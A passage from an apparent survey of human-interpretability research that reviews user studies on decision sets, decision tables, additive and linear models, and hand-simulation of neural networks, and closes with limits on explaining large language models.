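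One pair of experiments varied the size of the decision set, which had 2, 5 or 10 lines and 2 or 5 terms in each line's output. Another pair varied the number of intermediate concepts, which are combinations of conditions that several rules could use, between 1, 3 and 5. These concepts either had their own names and definitions or were written out in full wherever a rule needed them. The last pair varied how often the features of the given case appeared in the rules, from 2 to 5 times. Every participant answered prediction, verification and counterfactual questions.

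The table gives the estimated cost of each kind of complexity, with the range covering the food and medicine experiments.

| What the researchers changed | Range tested | Extra time for a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Lines | 2 to 10 | 1.0 to 1.2 seconds per line |
| Terms in each output | 2 to 5 | 1.6 to 2.4 seconds per term |
| Intermediate concepts | 1 to 5 | 5.9 to 6.0 seconds per concept |
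| Naming the concepts separately | No or yes | 7.9 to 13 seconds |
| Repetitions of relevant features | 2 to 5 | 0.9 to 1.9 seconds per repetition |

Going from the fewest concepts to the most could add about 20 seconds, while extra length added about 10. Repetition added a few seconds at most, and its effect was not statistically significant. This is encouraging for decision sets because it suggests that rules that restate their conditions slow readers only a little. Lage and colleagues conclude that designers have worried too much about overlap between rules and should focus more on length and new concepts.

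(The effects of length were significant in only one of the two domains. The text names the recipes, but the table of results puts the significant effects under medicine. The same mismatch recurs elsewhere in the paper, so one of the two probably has the labels swapped. It matters little, because the effects went in the same direction in both domains.)

The ranking of concepts above length is less certain than it looks, because the experiments that compared concepts with lines also compared necessary steps with unnecessary ones. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019), the technical report on the same experiments, explains that participants needed every intermediate concept to reach the answer. Each extra concept therefore added a step they could not skip, whereas they could often glance at an extra line and pass over it. Piltaver and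 colleagues' results suggest that this difference matters, since the tests readers had to go through slowed them down more than the leaves they could ignore.

An earlier study by the same group also gives a different ranking. Narayanan and colleagues used only verification questions and found that each extra line added 3.3 to 3.8 seconds, about three times the later estimate. Over the range they tested, length added 26 to 30 seconds and new concepts added 18 to 34 seconds, so the two had about the same effect. In both studies, repetition mattered less than new concepts.

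In the later study, length, concepts and repetition had no significant effect on accuracy. People took longer over a set of ten lines than over a set of two, but their performance did not collapse as it did between four and five variables in the study by Halford and colleagues. This is what one would expect if following rules consists of many small, manageable steps.

People answered counterfactual questions significantly less accurately than prediction questions in five of the six experiments. In the experiments on length, the odds of answering a counterfactual question correctly were roughly a quarter of the odds for a prediction question in one domain and less than a fifth in the other. The gap is more striking because counterfactual questions had only two possible answers, so guessing would be right half the time.

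A likely reason is that these questions contain two cases. The reader has to work out whether the recommendation suits the alien, change one of its symptoms, work it out again, and compare the two verdicts. They have to remember the first verdict while repeating the procedure with nearly identical facts, which the earlier memory experiments suggest are easy to mix up. The wording may also have contributed. People were asked whether the verdict would change, so the correct answer was "no change" when a treatment failed both before and after the change. The researchers gave each type of question its own colour because people had found the verification and counterfactual questions hard to tell apart, so some of the wrong answers may have been correct answers to the other type of question.

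### Why naming a concept slowed readers down

Lage and colleagues found that people were 8 to 13 seconds slower when rules referred to a combination of conditions by name than when the rules spelled it out. They had expected names to help, because a name shortens every rule that uses the same combination. Narayanan and colleagues had earlier found a difference of 12 to 15 seconds, and their participants tended to rate the versions with names lower.

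The names in these experiments did not refer to chunks in the psychologists' sense, so this result need not contradict the advice to put information into chunks. In one of Narayanan and colleagues' examples, an alien counts as "windy" if it is checking the news or coughing. Participants had nothing in long-term memory linking those conditions, so they had to learn the word as an extra item, just as Smith's volunteers had to learn his scheme for grouping digits.

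The design also limited how much the names could help. According to the technical report, each named concept appeared only twice in the rules, so naming it saved the reader from reading one long phrase a second time but added a line to find and read. Readers also had to leave the rule, look up the definition and come back, much as Crichton and colleagues' participants did when they looked up a variable. Lage and colleagues suggest that people may prefer one long line to two short ones, or that the definitions made the set harder to scan.

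Familiar names may well work differently. Lage and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Ute Schmid and others in which recognisable intermediate concepts sometimes made people faster. Piltaver and colleagues showed people the same tree with meaningful labels and with meaningless ones. The average rating was 1.54 on a scale where 0 meant no difference and 3 meant that the meaningful version was much more comprehensible. These ratings are opinions rather than measurements of speed, but they are consistent with familiar names being helpful.

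In rules for loan officers, "overstretched borrower" could be a useful name for a set of conditions if the officers already use the term and the bank defines it as they do. If a term is new and appears only twice, writing out the conditions is probably better.

### Tables against trees and rules

Layout can matter even when the logic stays the same. The bank's policy also fits into a decision table:

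| Late payments | Income | Debts | Years in job | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | Any | Any | Any | Refuse |
| 0 to 2 | $60,000 or more | Any | Any | Approve |
| 0 to 2 | Under $60,000 | Under $15,000 | 2 or more | Approve |
| 0 to 2 | Under $60,000 | Under $15,000 | Under 2 | Refuse |
| 0 to 2 | Under $60,000 | $15,000 or more | Any | Refuse |

In a decision table, exactly one row applies to each applicant, so the reader has no order to remember and no conflict to resolve. Each feature has its own column, so the reader doesn't have to search every rule for it. However, every combination of feature values needs a row, and the number of rows can grow quickly as a policy becomes more complicated.

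*An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues, 2011) compared decision tables with binary trees, ordinary if-then rules and oblique rules, whose conditions can combine several features in one weighted sum. People were significantly more accurate, faster and more confident with tables, and said tables were the easiest to use. According to Piltaver and colleagues, the participants were business students with no experience of any of the formats, and their tasks were to classify a case, check a statement against a model and decide whether two models were equivalent.

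The measures agree, so the result is strong for beginners, but it doesn't show that tables are the best format everywhere. The models in the experiment chose between only two outcomes, and people who use trees every day might do better with trees. Lage and colleagues cite a 1992 study by Girish Subramanian and others in which people preferred trees to tables when the subject was games. In a 2011 survey by Hiva Allahyari and Niklas Lavesson, 50 students compared pairs of models, and trees seemed more understandable than rules.

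### When the larger model seems easier

Lage and colleagues cite Allahyari and Lavesson's survey as evidence that larger models can sometimes be easier to interpret, while Piltaver and colleagues cite it for nearly the opposite, a negative correlation between complexity and understandability. Both descriptions could be partly right, since Allahyari and Lavesson established the negative correlation for at least one of their two datasets but did not claim it for both. The students in the survey judged how understandable the models seemed, and a model that seems understandable may still be slow to use.

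A larger model can also be easier to understand because it leaves less out. Lage and colleagues mention a 2013 study by Todd Kulesza and others that varied how complete the explanations of a recommendation system were, and found that people needed the more complete ones to form an accurate picture of how the system worked. This is compatible with the finding that extra lines slow people down. If a bank deleted the rule about debts and job history from its policy, the remaining rules would be just as easy to apply, but readers would have a worse idea of who gets a loan.

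When Piltaver and colleagues' participants rated 11 trees as wholes, the number of leaves predicted their ratings almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.97. When they used a tree to answer questions, the depth of the answer mattered more. Someone who asks users which of two trees is simpler will therefore learn about the trees' size, and may choose the one that makes the most common decisions slower to check.

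Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2019), in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, distinguish comprehensibility from plausibility, which people often conflate. A model is more comprehensible than another if people make fewer mistakes when applying it to new cases, and more plausible if people are more likely to accept it. Two of their example rules predict that a city has a high quality of life. The first applies if many events take place there, and the second if the city has at least 18 bands and more than one airline was founded there in 2000. Both rules are easy to apply, but people found the first much more convincing.

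They then showed people pairs of rules, one short and one long, that covered similar numbers of cases. The rules were about traffic accidents, quality of life in cities, film ratings and poisonous mushrooms, topics the researchers chose so that participants could understand the rules but not reliably tell which were valid. In all their experiments, they collected nearly 3,000 judgements from 390 people. People did not generally prefer shorter rules, and in two of the four domains they preferred the longer ones.

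People's acceptance of a model is an unreliable sign that they have checked it. Extra conditions give the reader more to verify but can also make a rule sound better informed. A loan officer may find a refusal more convincing because it cites five facts instead of two, even if the officer has checked only two of the five.

Lage and colleagues found that difficulty ratings largely followed response times, which would make it much easier to test explanations by asking users what they think. But Mechanical Turk workers earn a fixed sum per task, so quicker questions pay more per hour. The researchers acknowledge that participants may have disliked slow questions for that reason.

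### The recruits who did not count

Lage and colleagues recruited 900 people and analysed the responses of 367. To be included, participants had to answer every question correctly in at least one of two practice sets, and 527 did not. The researchers excluded another six who spent more than five minutes on a single question.

The researchers offer two explanations for so many failures. The technical report emphasises people who were rushing to collect their payment. If that accounts for most of the failures, excluding these people removed noise and left a fair picture of those who were trying. The conference paper suggests that the tasks were hard for laypeople because the researchers had designed them for experts. In that case, a large share of the public could not reliably follow a decision set even after a tutorial, and the practice questions are the most important result about accuracy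 in the study. The published figures do not show how many people failed for each reason.

The exclusions matter much more for the finding that complexity did not reduce accuracy than for the findings about time, because they removed the people most likely to make mistakes with a long decision set. Each participant saw every level of complexity in their experiment, so the time comparisons still show how the same people slowed down as the rules became harder, at least among people who could already follow rules. But the analysis of time counted only correct answers, so it left out cases where someone lost track of the rules and answered wrongly.

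Narayanan and colleagues excluded fewer people, keeping 452 of 600, and found that longer decision sets did reduce accuracy, significantly in the medical domain. The looser filter may not explain the different result, because the two studies also differed in other ways. Accuracy in the medical domain was higher when there were more intermediate concepts, perhaps because the harder questions made people concentrate.

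Under a deadline, people would probably make errors on some of the questions that otherwise just take them longer. In pilot studies for the later experiments, accuracy was much lower when people had to answer quickly or within a time limit, because they guessed rather than risk giving no answer. The main experiments allowed up to five minutes a question, and an employee with a pile of loan files may not have that long.

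## Adding up linear and additive models, by reading and from memory

To follow a rule, a reader compares numbers. To follow an additive model, they have to do a sum. *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* (2025) gives the general formula:

*f*(*x*) = *β*₀ + *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + … + *f*ₙ(*x*ₙ)

Each *x* is the value of one feature, and each numbered *f* is a shape function, the line or curve that turns that value into a contribution. The intercept *β*₀ is a constant added to every total. A link function may then convert the total into another quantity, such as a probability. In a linear model, every shape function is a straight line, so each contribution is a weight multiplied by a value.

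Designers can draw an additive model as one graph per feature. *SeqMaestro* (2026) describes a model of genetic sequences with ten features and no interaction terms (terms that depend on two features at once), so ten graphs show the whole model.

### Carrying a total through four features

Suppose the bank replaces its whole-number points with more precise weights and lets income's contribution to the score follow a curve. The applicant from the earlier examples might then score as follows.

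| Term | Working | Contribution | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept | Constant | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| Income | Height of the curve at $40,000 | +2.60 | 2.10 |
| Debts | 10 thousands × −0.14 | −1.40 | 0.70 |
| Late payments | 2 × −0.85 | −1.70 | −1.00 |
| Years in job | 3 × 0.45 | +1.35 | 0.35 |

The total is above zero, so the bank approves the loan. If the model is a logistic regression, the link function turns 0.35 into a probability of about 59%.

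With the page in view, the hardest step is the last row, where the reader has to remember −1.00, including the minus sign, while multiplying 3 by 0.45. No step relates more than three numbers, but stopping partway can be worse than not adding at all, since anyone who stopped after the late payments would have refused this applicant.

*Interactivity mitigates the impact of working memory depletion on mental arithmetic performance* describes how people add a long series of numbers scattered over a page. They silently rehearse the latest total, keep track of which numbers they have already added, and look for the easiest one to add next. With a table and a pencil, as in the worksheets that Slack and colleagues made for logistic regression, people can add the numbers in the order listed and write down each total instead of rehearsing it.

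People can get sums wrong even when their memory is adequate. In *Number perseveration in healthy subjects*, 300 people did a serial addition whose answer was 4,100. Of the 230 who got it wrong, 184 answered 5,000. The participants' memory spans were normal, and those with longer spans were no more likely to be right. If people had forgotten the running total, their wrong answers should have varied much more. A mistake in carrying a digit is a more likely cause, and a larger working memory would probably not have prevented it.

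### What a curve costs the reader

When a contribution follows a curve, the reader has a shape to take in instead of a weight to multiply. Abdul, von der Weth and colleagues (2020), in *COGAM*, tried to measure the effort this takes. They divide a curve wherever it changes direction, so its number of "visual chunks" is its number of turning points plus one. A curve that rises, dips and rises again has two turning points and three visual chunks. (These are stretches of a line, not chunks in the psychologists' sense.)

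A feature with a straight-line effect can have its own graph or a "lollipop", a bar with a dot at the end that marks the weight. To find out how much each of these costs a reader, Abdul and colleagues timed 305 people as they studied charts of a model that predicts house prices. There were 27 versions, with 4, 8 or 12 features and different shares of curves, straight lines and lollipops. People knew that the charts would disappear before the questions began, so the times reflect memorising as well as reading. The result was a formula for the load of a whole set of charts:

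load = visual chunks in curves + 1.83 × straight-line graphs + 0.686 × lollipops

The last weight looks like a mistake. It matches the cognitive load of a lollipop relative to a straight-line graph, but the formula needs the load relative to a visual chunk, which is about 1.2 by the study's figures. Showing a feature as a lollipop still adds the least load. A typical curve in the study had between three and four visual chunks, so a lollipop added about a third as much load as a curve.

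The timings give little support to the idea that each bend in a curve adds reading time. Abdul and colleagues' analysis had separate terms for the number of curves and the number of visual chunks in them. For a given number of curves, more chunks went with slightly shorter times. The two effects were hard to separate, because the number of chunks rose almost in step with the number of curves. Abdul and colleagues suggest that people process several chunks of a curve in a batch. Their analysis left about two-thirds of the variation in reading time unexplained.

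Kruschel, Bohlen and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots*, give better evidence about bends. They took 144 curves from additive models of real data, removed the labels, and asked 57 people to rate the mental effort each one required from 1 to 9. Of the properties they tested, the number of kinks, meaning peaks and troughs, predicted the ratings best:

predicted effort = 1.724 + 1.377 × ln(1 + kinks)

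Because of the logarithm, each additional kink adds less to the score than the one before. Adding four kinks to a smooth curve raises its score from 1.7 to 3.9, but going from 46 kinks to fifty adds only about 0.1, for a score of 7.1. Presumably people see a jagged line with some overall trend rather than following fifty separate reversals.

Kruschel and colleagues present the number of kinks as an improvement on visual chunks, but Abdul and colleagues had defined visual chunks as "1 + kinks". Kruschel and colleagues' own version of visual chunks explained 85.7% of the variance in the ratings, almost as much as the 86.4% for kinks. Both figures describe averages over at least a dozen people per curve, so the formula would predict one person's rating much less well. The ratings also concern effort on single curves without context, whereas a loan officer might find even a smooth curve baffling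 if it showed that the safest borrowers had the most debt.

Both counts leave out some of what a reader needs from a curve. If the contribution of income jumps at $60,000 and never falls, the curve has no turning points and counts as one visual chunk, the same as a straight line. But an applicant earning $59,000 would most want to know about the jump.

### Slower to learn, better for answering questions

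Abdul and colleagues used their measure to simplify additive models. Their method drops the least predictive features, turns nearly straight curves into lollipops and smooths the remaining curves. It tries many combinations of these changes, so a designer can choose a suitable balance of load and accuracy. On Boston house prices, one version was about as accurate as the full additive model. Its estimated load was similar to that of a sparse linear model, which has only weights and leaves out minor features. They tested this version on people and acknowledge that it was a best case for their method.

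Of 1,858 people who attempted the main study, 398 passed a screening test on reading charts, though the group sizes add up to only 381. Each person studied one of the three models and then reproduced parts of it from memory, drawing curves and setting weights with a slider. People took longer to study the full additive model and reproduced it less accurately. Study time and accuracy were about the same for the simplified model and the sparse linear one.

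Some of the difference in recall comes from the task, since people had to recall only one number for a weight but had to draw a whole curve. When they only had to match each feature to its chart, all three groups did equally well, averaging 3.16 right out of 4, so people evidently remembered something about the curves that they could not draw.

The order reversed when the charts came back into view and people had to say how much the price would change if a feature went from one value to another. Those with the full additive model gave the most accurate answers, those with the simplified model came next, and those with the sparse linear model did worst. (Abdul and colleagues contradict themselves about which model people found easiest to understand.)

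This is an unusually easy counterfactual question because every other term cancels out. If the applicant's income rises from $40,000 to $50,000, the total changes by the difference between the heights of the income curve at those two points. With a curve, the reader looks up two numbers and subtracts, whereas with a lollipop the reader has to multiply the weight by the change in the feature. Participants complained about that multiplication and about negative weights. The full model had more on the page, but its curves left readers with less arithmetic to do. Its advantage would have been smaller if people had needed to say whether a decision would flip, because that depends on the total.

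Abdul and colleagues conclude from the failure rate in screening that most laypeople can't interpret such charts well. Some of the 1,460 who failed may have been hurrying through a paid task, as with the recruits Lage and colleagues excluded. Either way, the results describe people who read charts well, and a bank could not assume that its customers do.

### Two features, eight features and no formula at all

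Seeing a formula does not always help people predict its output. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment. Some people had a model that used all eight, and others had one that used only the number of bathrooms and the floor area. Some could see the model's formula, while others saw only its predictions.

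The models gave the same rounded predictions for nearly all the apartments, so differences between the groups came from the presentation. The two-feature model was:

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

An apartment with one bathroom and 750 square feet therefore came to $840,000, and participants saw predictions to the nearest $100,000.

The first experiment had 1,250 participants, including a group with no model. After ten practice apartments, those with a model guessed what it would predict for twelve new ones. People who could see the two-feature formula made the smallest errors. People who could see the eight-feature formula made the largest, even though they had everything they needed to calculate the exact answer. The gap between these two groups' errors was $129,000, on apartments with an average price of $1.2 million.

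Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had not planned to test whether the visible eight-feature model would be the hardest to predict, but they found the same result in a second experiment with 750 new people and prices a tenth as high. They did not record how people reached their guesses. Many probably never attempted eight multiplications for a flat fee of $2.50. Someone who gave up halfway could get a poor estimate, as in the loan example, whereas people with a black box could guess from the practice apartments. So the result shows how people handle a long formula on a screen, but they might still be able to follow it with pencil, paper and a reason to make the effort.

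The experiments also tested whether people would notice a bad prediction. One invented apartment had three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom and valued the apartment at about $1.5 million, which was clearly too high. People who could see the formula gave estimates closer to this figure than people who saw the model as a black box. A real apartment with two bathrooms in 750 square feet had sold for $649,000, but the two-feature model predicted $1.19 million. People with no model made smaller errors on this apartment than people with one, and among those with a model, seeing the formula made the errors larger.

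This is odd, because the formula shows exactly what went wrong. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues used its large weight on bathrooms to construct their test. They suggest that the detail on the screen distracted people from the strange combination of rooms, and that people who had predicted the model's output well then anchored on that figure, adjusting their own estimates too little from it.

The other two experiments help to separate these explanations. In the third, people priced every apartment themselves before they saw any model, and a visible formula no longer made them worse at correcting the model's mistakes. In the fourth, nobody had to guess the model's prediction, so they had no guess to anchor on. The visible formula again made people worse at correcting the model's mistakes, but the difference disappeared among those who saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination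 of bedrooms and bathrooms.

Participants' anchoring on their own guesses therefore can't be the whole explanation. Distraction fits the results well, but so does the possibility that a visible sum makes a price look justified until people have a reason to doubt it. The experiments did not test this second possibility.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues say they mean an overload of visual attention, not of working memory. If they are right, a person who could hold twenty numbers in mind might still overlook the third bathroom. They recommend flagging unusual cases, asking people for their own estimate first, and perhaps hiding the formula until someone asks for it. These remedies do not reduce the number of items to remember. Any of them would be easy to add to a loan officer's screen.

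### When the explanation disappears

People often have to predict a model's output without its formula in front of them. In *Rules or Weights?*, Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) compared how well people could do this after learning a decision tree or a set of weights. They first asked 24 students to think aloud as they predicted the output of an AI model that sorted mushrooms or wines into two types.

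Some students with weights did approximate arithmetic, multiplying the important values and ignoring small contributions. Others skipped the multiplication, remembered which features counted for or against a type, looked at whether each value was high or low, and formed an overall impression. Students with a tree followed the tests from the top. When the tree was hidden, they tried to recall each test in turn, and sometimes recalled the wrong one. One student compared a value with 0.56 instead of the correct threshold, 0.72. Crichton and colleagues saw the same kind of swap in people tracing programs.

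The main study had 340 participants, after the researchers excluded 300 others who failed questions about the instructions. Each person predicted the AI's answer 40 times, for mushrooms or wines described by six features, and saw the actual answer after each prediction. The explanation they were given was a tree, a set of weights or a mixture of the two, and it was visible in some trials and hidden in others. The AI was a small neural network, and the tree and weights were simplified imitations that agreed with it in 90% of the trials. Following the explanation perfectly would therefore score 90%, and guessing would score 50%.

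Hiding the tree reduced accuracy from 78.7% to 63.9% for mushrooms and from 74.8% to 63.9% for wine. Accuracy did not change significantly for either when the weights were hidden. Rawshan and colleagues conclude that people remember weights more easily than rules.

The wine results support this fairly well, because people with hidden weights still got 72.3% right. The mushroom results are less convincing. People who could see the weights scored only 65.6%, so their accuracy had little room to fall when the weights were hidden. The researchers think the tree did better on mushrooms because they followed a less linear pattern. The tutorial also gave people with weights a useful shortcut, which was to concentrate on the features that usually contributed most. Everyone saw the AI's answers, so some of what looks like memory for weights may be experience with mushrooms and wine.

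Rawshan and colleagues explain the difference with CoXAM, a computer model of how people use explanations. It takes its account of memory from ACT-R, an established psychological theory, in which each remembered fact has an activation, *A*:

*A* = ln(1/√*t*₁ + 1/√*t*₂ + …) − *m* + *ε*

Each *t* is the time since one past use of the fact, *m* is the number of mismatches between the fact and what the person is looking for, and *ε* is random noise. The person recalls the fact with the highest activation, if that activation exceeds a threshold.

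Suppose someone used the weight for debts three times, 4, 25 and 100 seconds ago. The sum is 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.8, and its logarithm is about −0.2. If they used the weight for late payments only once, 100 seconds ago, the sum is 0.1 and the logarithm is −2.3. With a threshold of −1 and no noise, they would remember the weight for debts but not the one for late payments. One mismatch would lower the activation for debts to −1.2, so they would fail to retrieve that weight too.

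In CoXAM, a weight is one fact to remember, but each test in a tree takes several: which feature to check, what the threshold is and where each branch leads. To get through three tests from memory, a person has to retrieve ten facts in order, including the final verdict, and one failure can send them down the wrong branch. But someone who forgets one weight out of six can still add up the rest and will often get the right answer. Mismatches in recall also cause more errors in a tree that tests the same feature twice, because the two thresholds are easy to confuse.

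CoXAM closely reproduced the pattern of human accuracy, with a correlation of 0.91 across twelve conditions. The match is less impressive because the researchers had adjusted three settings to fit each participant's answers to the same trials. In the simulations for wine, overall impressions were right 73.3% of the time, while approximate arithmetic was right 48.1% of the time, no better than guessing. For mushrooms, approximate arithmetic was right 62.7% of the time and overall impressions 52.8%. Because these figures come from simulations, they are hypotheses about which strategies work for real people.

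People also had to change one feature so that the AI would give the other answer. Some students given weights in the earlier study did this by division. One had a total of 290 and a weight of 90 for height, and reasoned that the height had to fall by a little over 3. Others repeated a change from an earlier trial. In the main study, people given weights succeeded in 43.6% of the wine trials, compared with 26.8% for people given trees. There was no significant difference for mushrooms.

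Reasoning errors can't explain all the failures, because much of the difficulty came from an explanation that did not match the AI closely enough. A person could move a wine just past a threshold in the tree without changing the answer of the neural network, which has no such threshold. In the simulations for wine with the tree in view, crossing a threshold changed the tree's answer 61% of the time but the network's only 33% of the time.

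### What the number of terms predicts

Rawshan and colleagues found that accuracy did not differ significantly between three weights and six, or between trees two and three tests deep. If people could handle only four items, they should have managed three weights much better than six. Size could still matter, because the study had about 28 people for each combination of explanation, size and topic, and could have missed a moderate effect. A tree with three levels also requires only one more comparison than a tree with two.

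Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues did find a large difference between two features and eight. They tested a wider range of feature counts, but their question was also more demanding. To classify a mushroom, a person only needs to know whether the total is positive, and can often ignore half the weights. To predict a price, they need every term that could noticeably change it. With six weights, a person may therefore need only two or three to classify a mushroom but all six to predict a price.

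The memory formula also counts against a fixed ceiling, because it has no term for the number of items. A longer list hurts recall only indirectly, when people use each item less often or confuse it with others. Someone who recalls a weight they last used two minutes ago is also drawing on long-term memory, which isn't subject to the limit of about four chunks. That limit is still relevant to the few numbers they have in mind during the calculation.

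Bo, Hao and Lim (2024), in *Incremental XAI*, treat memorability mainly as a matter of how many weights a person has to learn, but their method should also help memory through repeated use. In one of their examples, each bathroom adds $17,000 to the price of a typical house and $68,000 to the price of a large one. They teach $17,000 as the base and an extra $51,000 for large houses, rather than two separate totals. The learner still has two numbers to remember for bathrooms, but uses the base figure for every house, which should make it easier to remember. Where a weight is the same for both kinds of house, the learner has nothing extra to learn.

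## Where hand simulation stops: from small networks to large ones

Running a small neural network by hand seems to take the same kind of arithmetic as an additive model, only more of it. Slack and colleagues designed worksheets for doing this and tested how well people could run a network compared with a logistic regression and a decision tree.

Slack and colleagues recruited 1,000 people through Prolific, a website for paid research studies, and analysed the answers of the 930 who got a simple addition question right and said they had made a full effort. Everyone ran one model of each type, in random order. The models gave yes-or-no answers about invented data with two, three or five inputs. Each person worked out a model's output for one case, then answered a "what if" question about the output if one input changed. The researchers had also planned to use data with ten inputs, but dropped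 this after seeing how long people took in pilot studies.

| Model | Correct forward simulations | Correct "what if" answers | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 717 (77%) | 719 (77%) | 594 (64%) |
| Logistic regression | 592 (64%) | 579 (62%) | 425 (46%) |
| Neural network | 556 (60%) | 499 (54%) | 337 (36%) |

Half the correct answers were "yes", and half the changes altered the answer, so someone who guessed would get each question right about 50% of the time and both right about 25% of the time.

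Slack and colleagues conclude that all three models were simulatable because people beat guessing on all three, which is a low bar. If everyone either worked out the answer or guessed, the network's score of 60% would mean that only about 20% of people had worked it out, compared with 54% for the tree.

The "what if" answers about the network were not significantly better than chance. The researchers used a strict test, multiplying every p-value by 28 to allow for the number of comparisons they had considered. Without that correction the p-value would have been about 0.03, so people may have understood the network slightly. But being right 54% of the time would be little help to the users Slack and colleagues have in mind, such as a defence lawyer checking a client's risk score.

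Participants in Piltaver and colleagues' study almost always classified animals correctly with a tree, so a score of 77% probably includes some people who hurried or misread the instructions. Slack and colleagues suspect that some participants never understood the tasks for the other two models.

### A worksheet with no empty boxes

The two questions put very different loads on memory. For forward simulation, the worksheets for the logistic regression and the network had a box for every intermediate result. For the "what if" question, people could see the numbers they had entered earlier but had no boxes for new ones. Anyone who had made a mistake the first time was also reasoning from a wrong number.

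One sample worksheet shows what a good answer involved. The inputs were −85 and −17, and the three units in the network's first layer came to 206.54, 16.42 and 0. In the next layer all three totals were negative, so the units became zero. That left only a constant of −4.78, and the answer was "no". The person then had to say what would happen if the first input were −89.

A person can answer quickly by noticing that this change raises the two active units and leaves the third at zero. Neither active unit has a positive weight in the next layer, so the totals there stay below zero and the answer is still "no". This takes almost no arithmetic, but the person has to follow the change through the layers and remember its direction at each stage.

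People spent much less time on the "what if" questions than on forward simulation. Slack and colleagues take this as a sign that people were reasoning about the change instead of recalculating everything, an approach that mostly failed for the network.

### Counting operations

Slack and colleagues wanted a measure of work that would apply to any type of model, so they counted the arithmetic operations and true-or-false checks a computer performs when it runs the model on a given input. In their decision tree example, one input goes through five tests and takes 17 operations in total, while another goes through ten tests and takes 32.

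Each test takes three operations: looking up a value, checking whether the path has ended, and choosing a branch. The end of the path adds two more, so a path with five tests takes 3 × 5 + 2 = 17 operations and a path with ten takes 3 × 10 + 2 = 32. Lipton's balanced tree with 1,023 tests would also take 32 operations for any input.

Simulation time rose with the number of operations. Some people spent more than 30 minutes simulating a network, and Slack and colleagues think these people kept going because they feared losing their pay. An employee with other work to do would probably have stopped.

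The evidence on accuracy is weaker than the paper's abstract implies. For trees, accuracy clearly fell as the number of operations increased, but there was no clear trend within the logistic regressions or the networks. The networks also needed more operations than any of the logistic regressions, so comparing the two can't separate the effect of more operations from the effect of model type.

The same problem affects the paper's most striking suggestion, that people struggle with models of more than about 100 operations. It comes from the largest networks, which participants consistently failed to interpret. Nobody received a tree or a logistic regression of that size, partly because it would have been too large to display. The limit could therefore belong to networks, to the worksheets or to long calculations in general. (Even the size of the networks is uncertain. A footnote describes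 one hidden layer of three units, but the sample worksheet has two.)

Counting operations also gives each one the same weight, regardless of how hard it is for a person. A computer needs an operation to check whether a path has ended, but a person sees it at a glance. Multiplying −2.42 by −85 also counts as one operation, but many people would use a calculator for it.

### How small errors add up

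A simple formula shows how quickly occasional slips accumulate. If a person gets each operation right with probability *r*, and mistakes are independent, the probability of getting all *n* operations right is:

*P* = *rⁿ*

If the person is 99% reliable on each operation, the probability of finishing without a mistake is 0.84 for 17 operations, 0.72 for 32, and 0.37 for 100. These figures illustrate the formula and are not estimates of how Slack and colleagues' participants performed.

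The assumption that mistakes are independent is doubtful, because someone who misunderstands the rule about negative totals will get it wrong in unit after unit. When mistakes cluster in certain people like this, more people finish without any mistakes than the formula predicts, and the rest make several.

A wrong step can also lead to the right answer. One of the negative totals in the sample worksheet was −221.19, so the unit would still have become zero after a multiplication error of 50. If any mistake turned the final answer into a coin toss, a person who got each operation right 99% of the time would still answer correctly 68% of the time after 100 operations.

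Careful rechecking lets a person complete more operations without a mistake, but only in proportion to how much it lowers the error rate. If it catches nine mistakes out of ten, reliability per operation rises from 99% to 99.9%. The person then has about a 90% chance of completing 100 operations without a mistake, but only about a 37% chance of completing 1,000, the same as for 100 operations without rechecking.

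Even if paper relieved working memory of every intermediate result, a person could not simulate a large language model by hand. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), the company's model Claude performs billions of computations for every word it writes. A person doing one computation a second, without sleep, would need almost 32 years to do a billion, and at a rate of one mistake per thousand would make a million mistakes.

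### Fourteen years of reading

In *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, Suzuki and Wang (2026) calculate how long a person would take to inspect a large model by reading its parameters instead of running it. A model with 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, occupies 56 billion bits at eight bits per parameter. People read English non-fiction at about 238 words a minute. At 4.6 characters per word and seven bits per character, someone reading day and night would get through about 4 billion bits a year, so the parameters would take 14 years.

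An estimate based on prose reading speed is too optimistic, because that speed depends on the words being familiar and fairly predictable, and parameters are just numbers. At one number a second, reading 7 billion parameters would take about 220 years.

Remembering them is even less realistic. Suzuki and Wang cite the world record for reciting the digits of pi, which is 70,000 digits, or about 233,000 bits. The small model is about 240,000 times that size.

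### Why an exact explanation may have to be long

Nobody needs to read the parameters if there is a short explanation of what they do. Suzuki and Wang prove that such an explanation can't always be exact. Under their theorem, an AI that works in a complex environment and performs well can't have an explanation that is both interpretable and completely faithful.

They call an explanation completely faithful only if a fixed program can use it to calculate, to any desired precision, the probability of each output the AI could give. For interpretability they require only that the explanation be short. A short explanation may still be baffling, but people can't take in one that is too long, so a proof that rules out short explanations also rules out interpretable ones.

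For an input *x* and an answer *y*, the main inequality is:

−log *Q*(*y*|*x*) + *L* + 2 log(*L* + 1) ≥ *C*(*y*|*x*) + *c*

*Q*(*y*|*x*) is the probability that the AI gives answer *y*, so the first term is small when that answer is likely. *L* is the length of the explanation in bits. *C*(*y*|*x*) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the answer, the length of the shortest program that produces it from the input, and *c* is a fixed constant. Averaging the inequality over the inputs and correct answers of a real environment makes it apply to the AI's performance there.

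The reasoning comes from data compression. With a completely faithful explanation, a computer can work out how probable each answer is. A code can then pick out the right answer, and the more probable that answer is, the shorter the code can be. The explanation and the code make up a program that produces the answer, so together they are at least as long as the shortest such program. If the AI performs well, the code is short, so a complex answer requires a long explanation.

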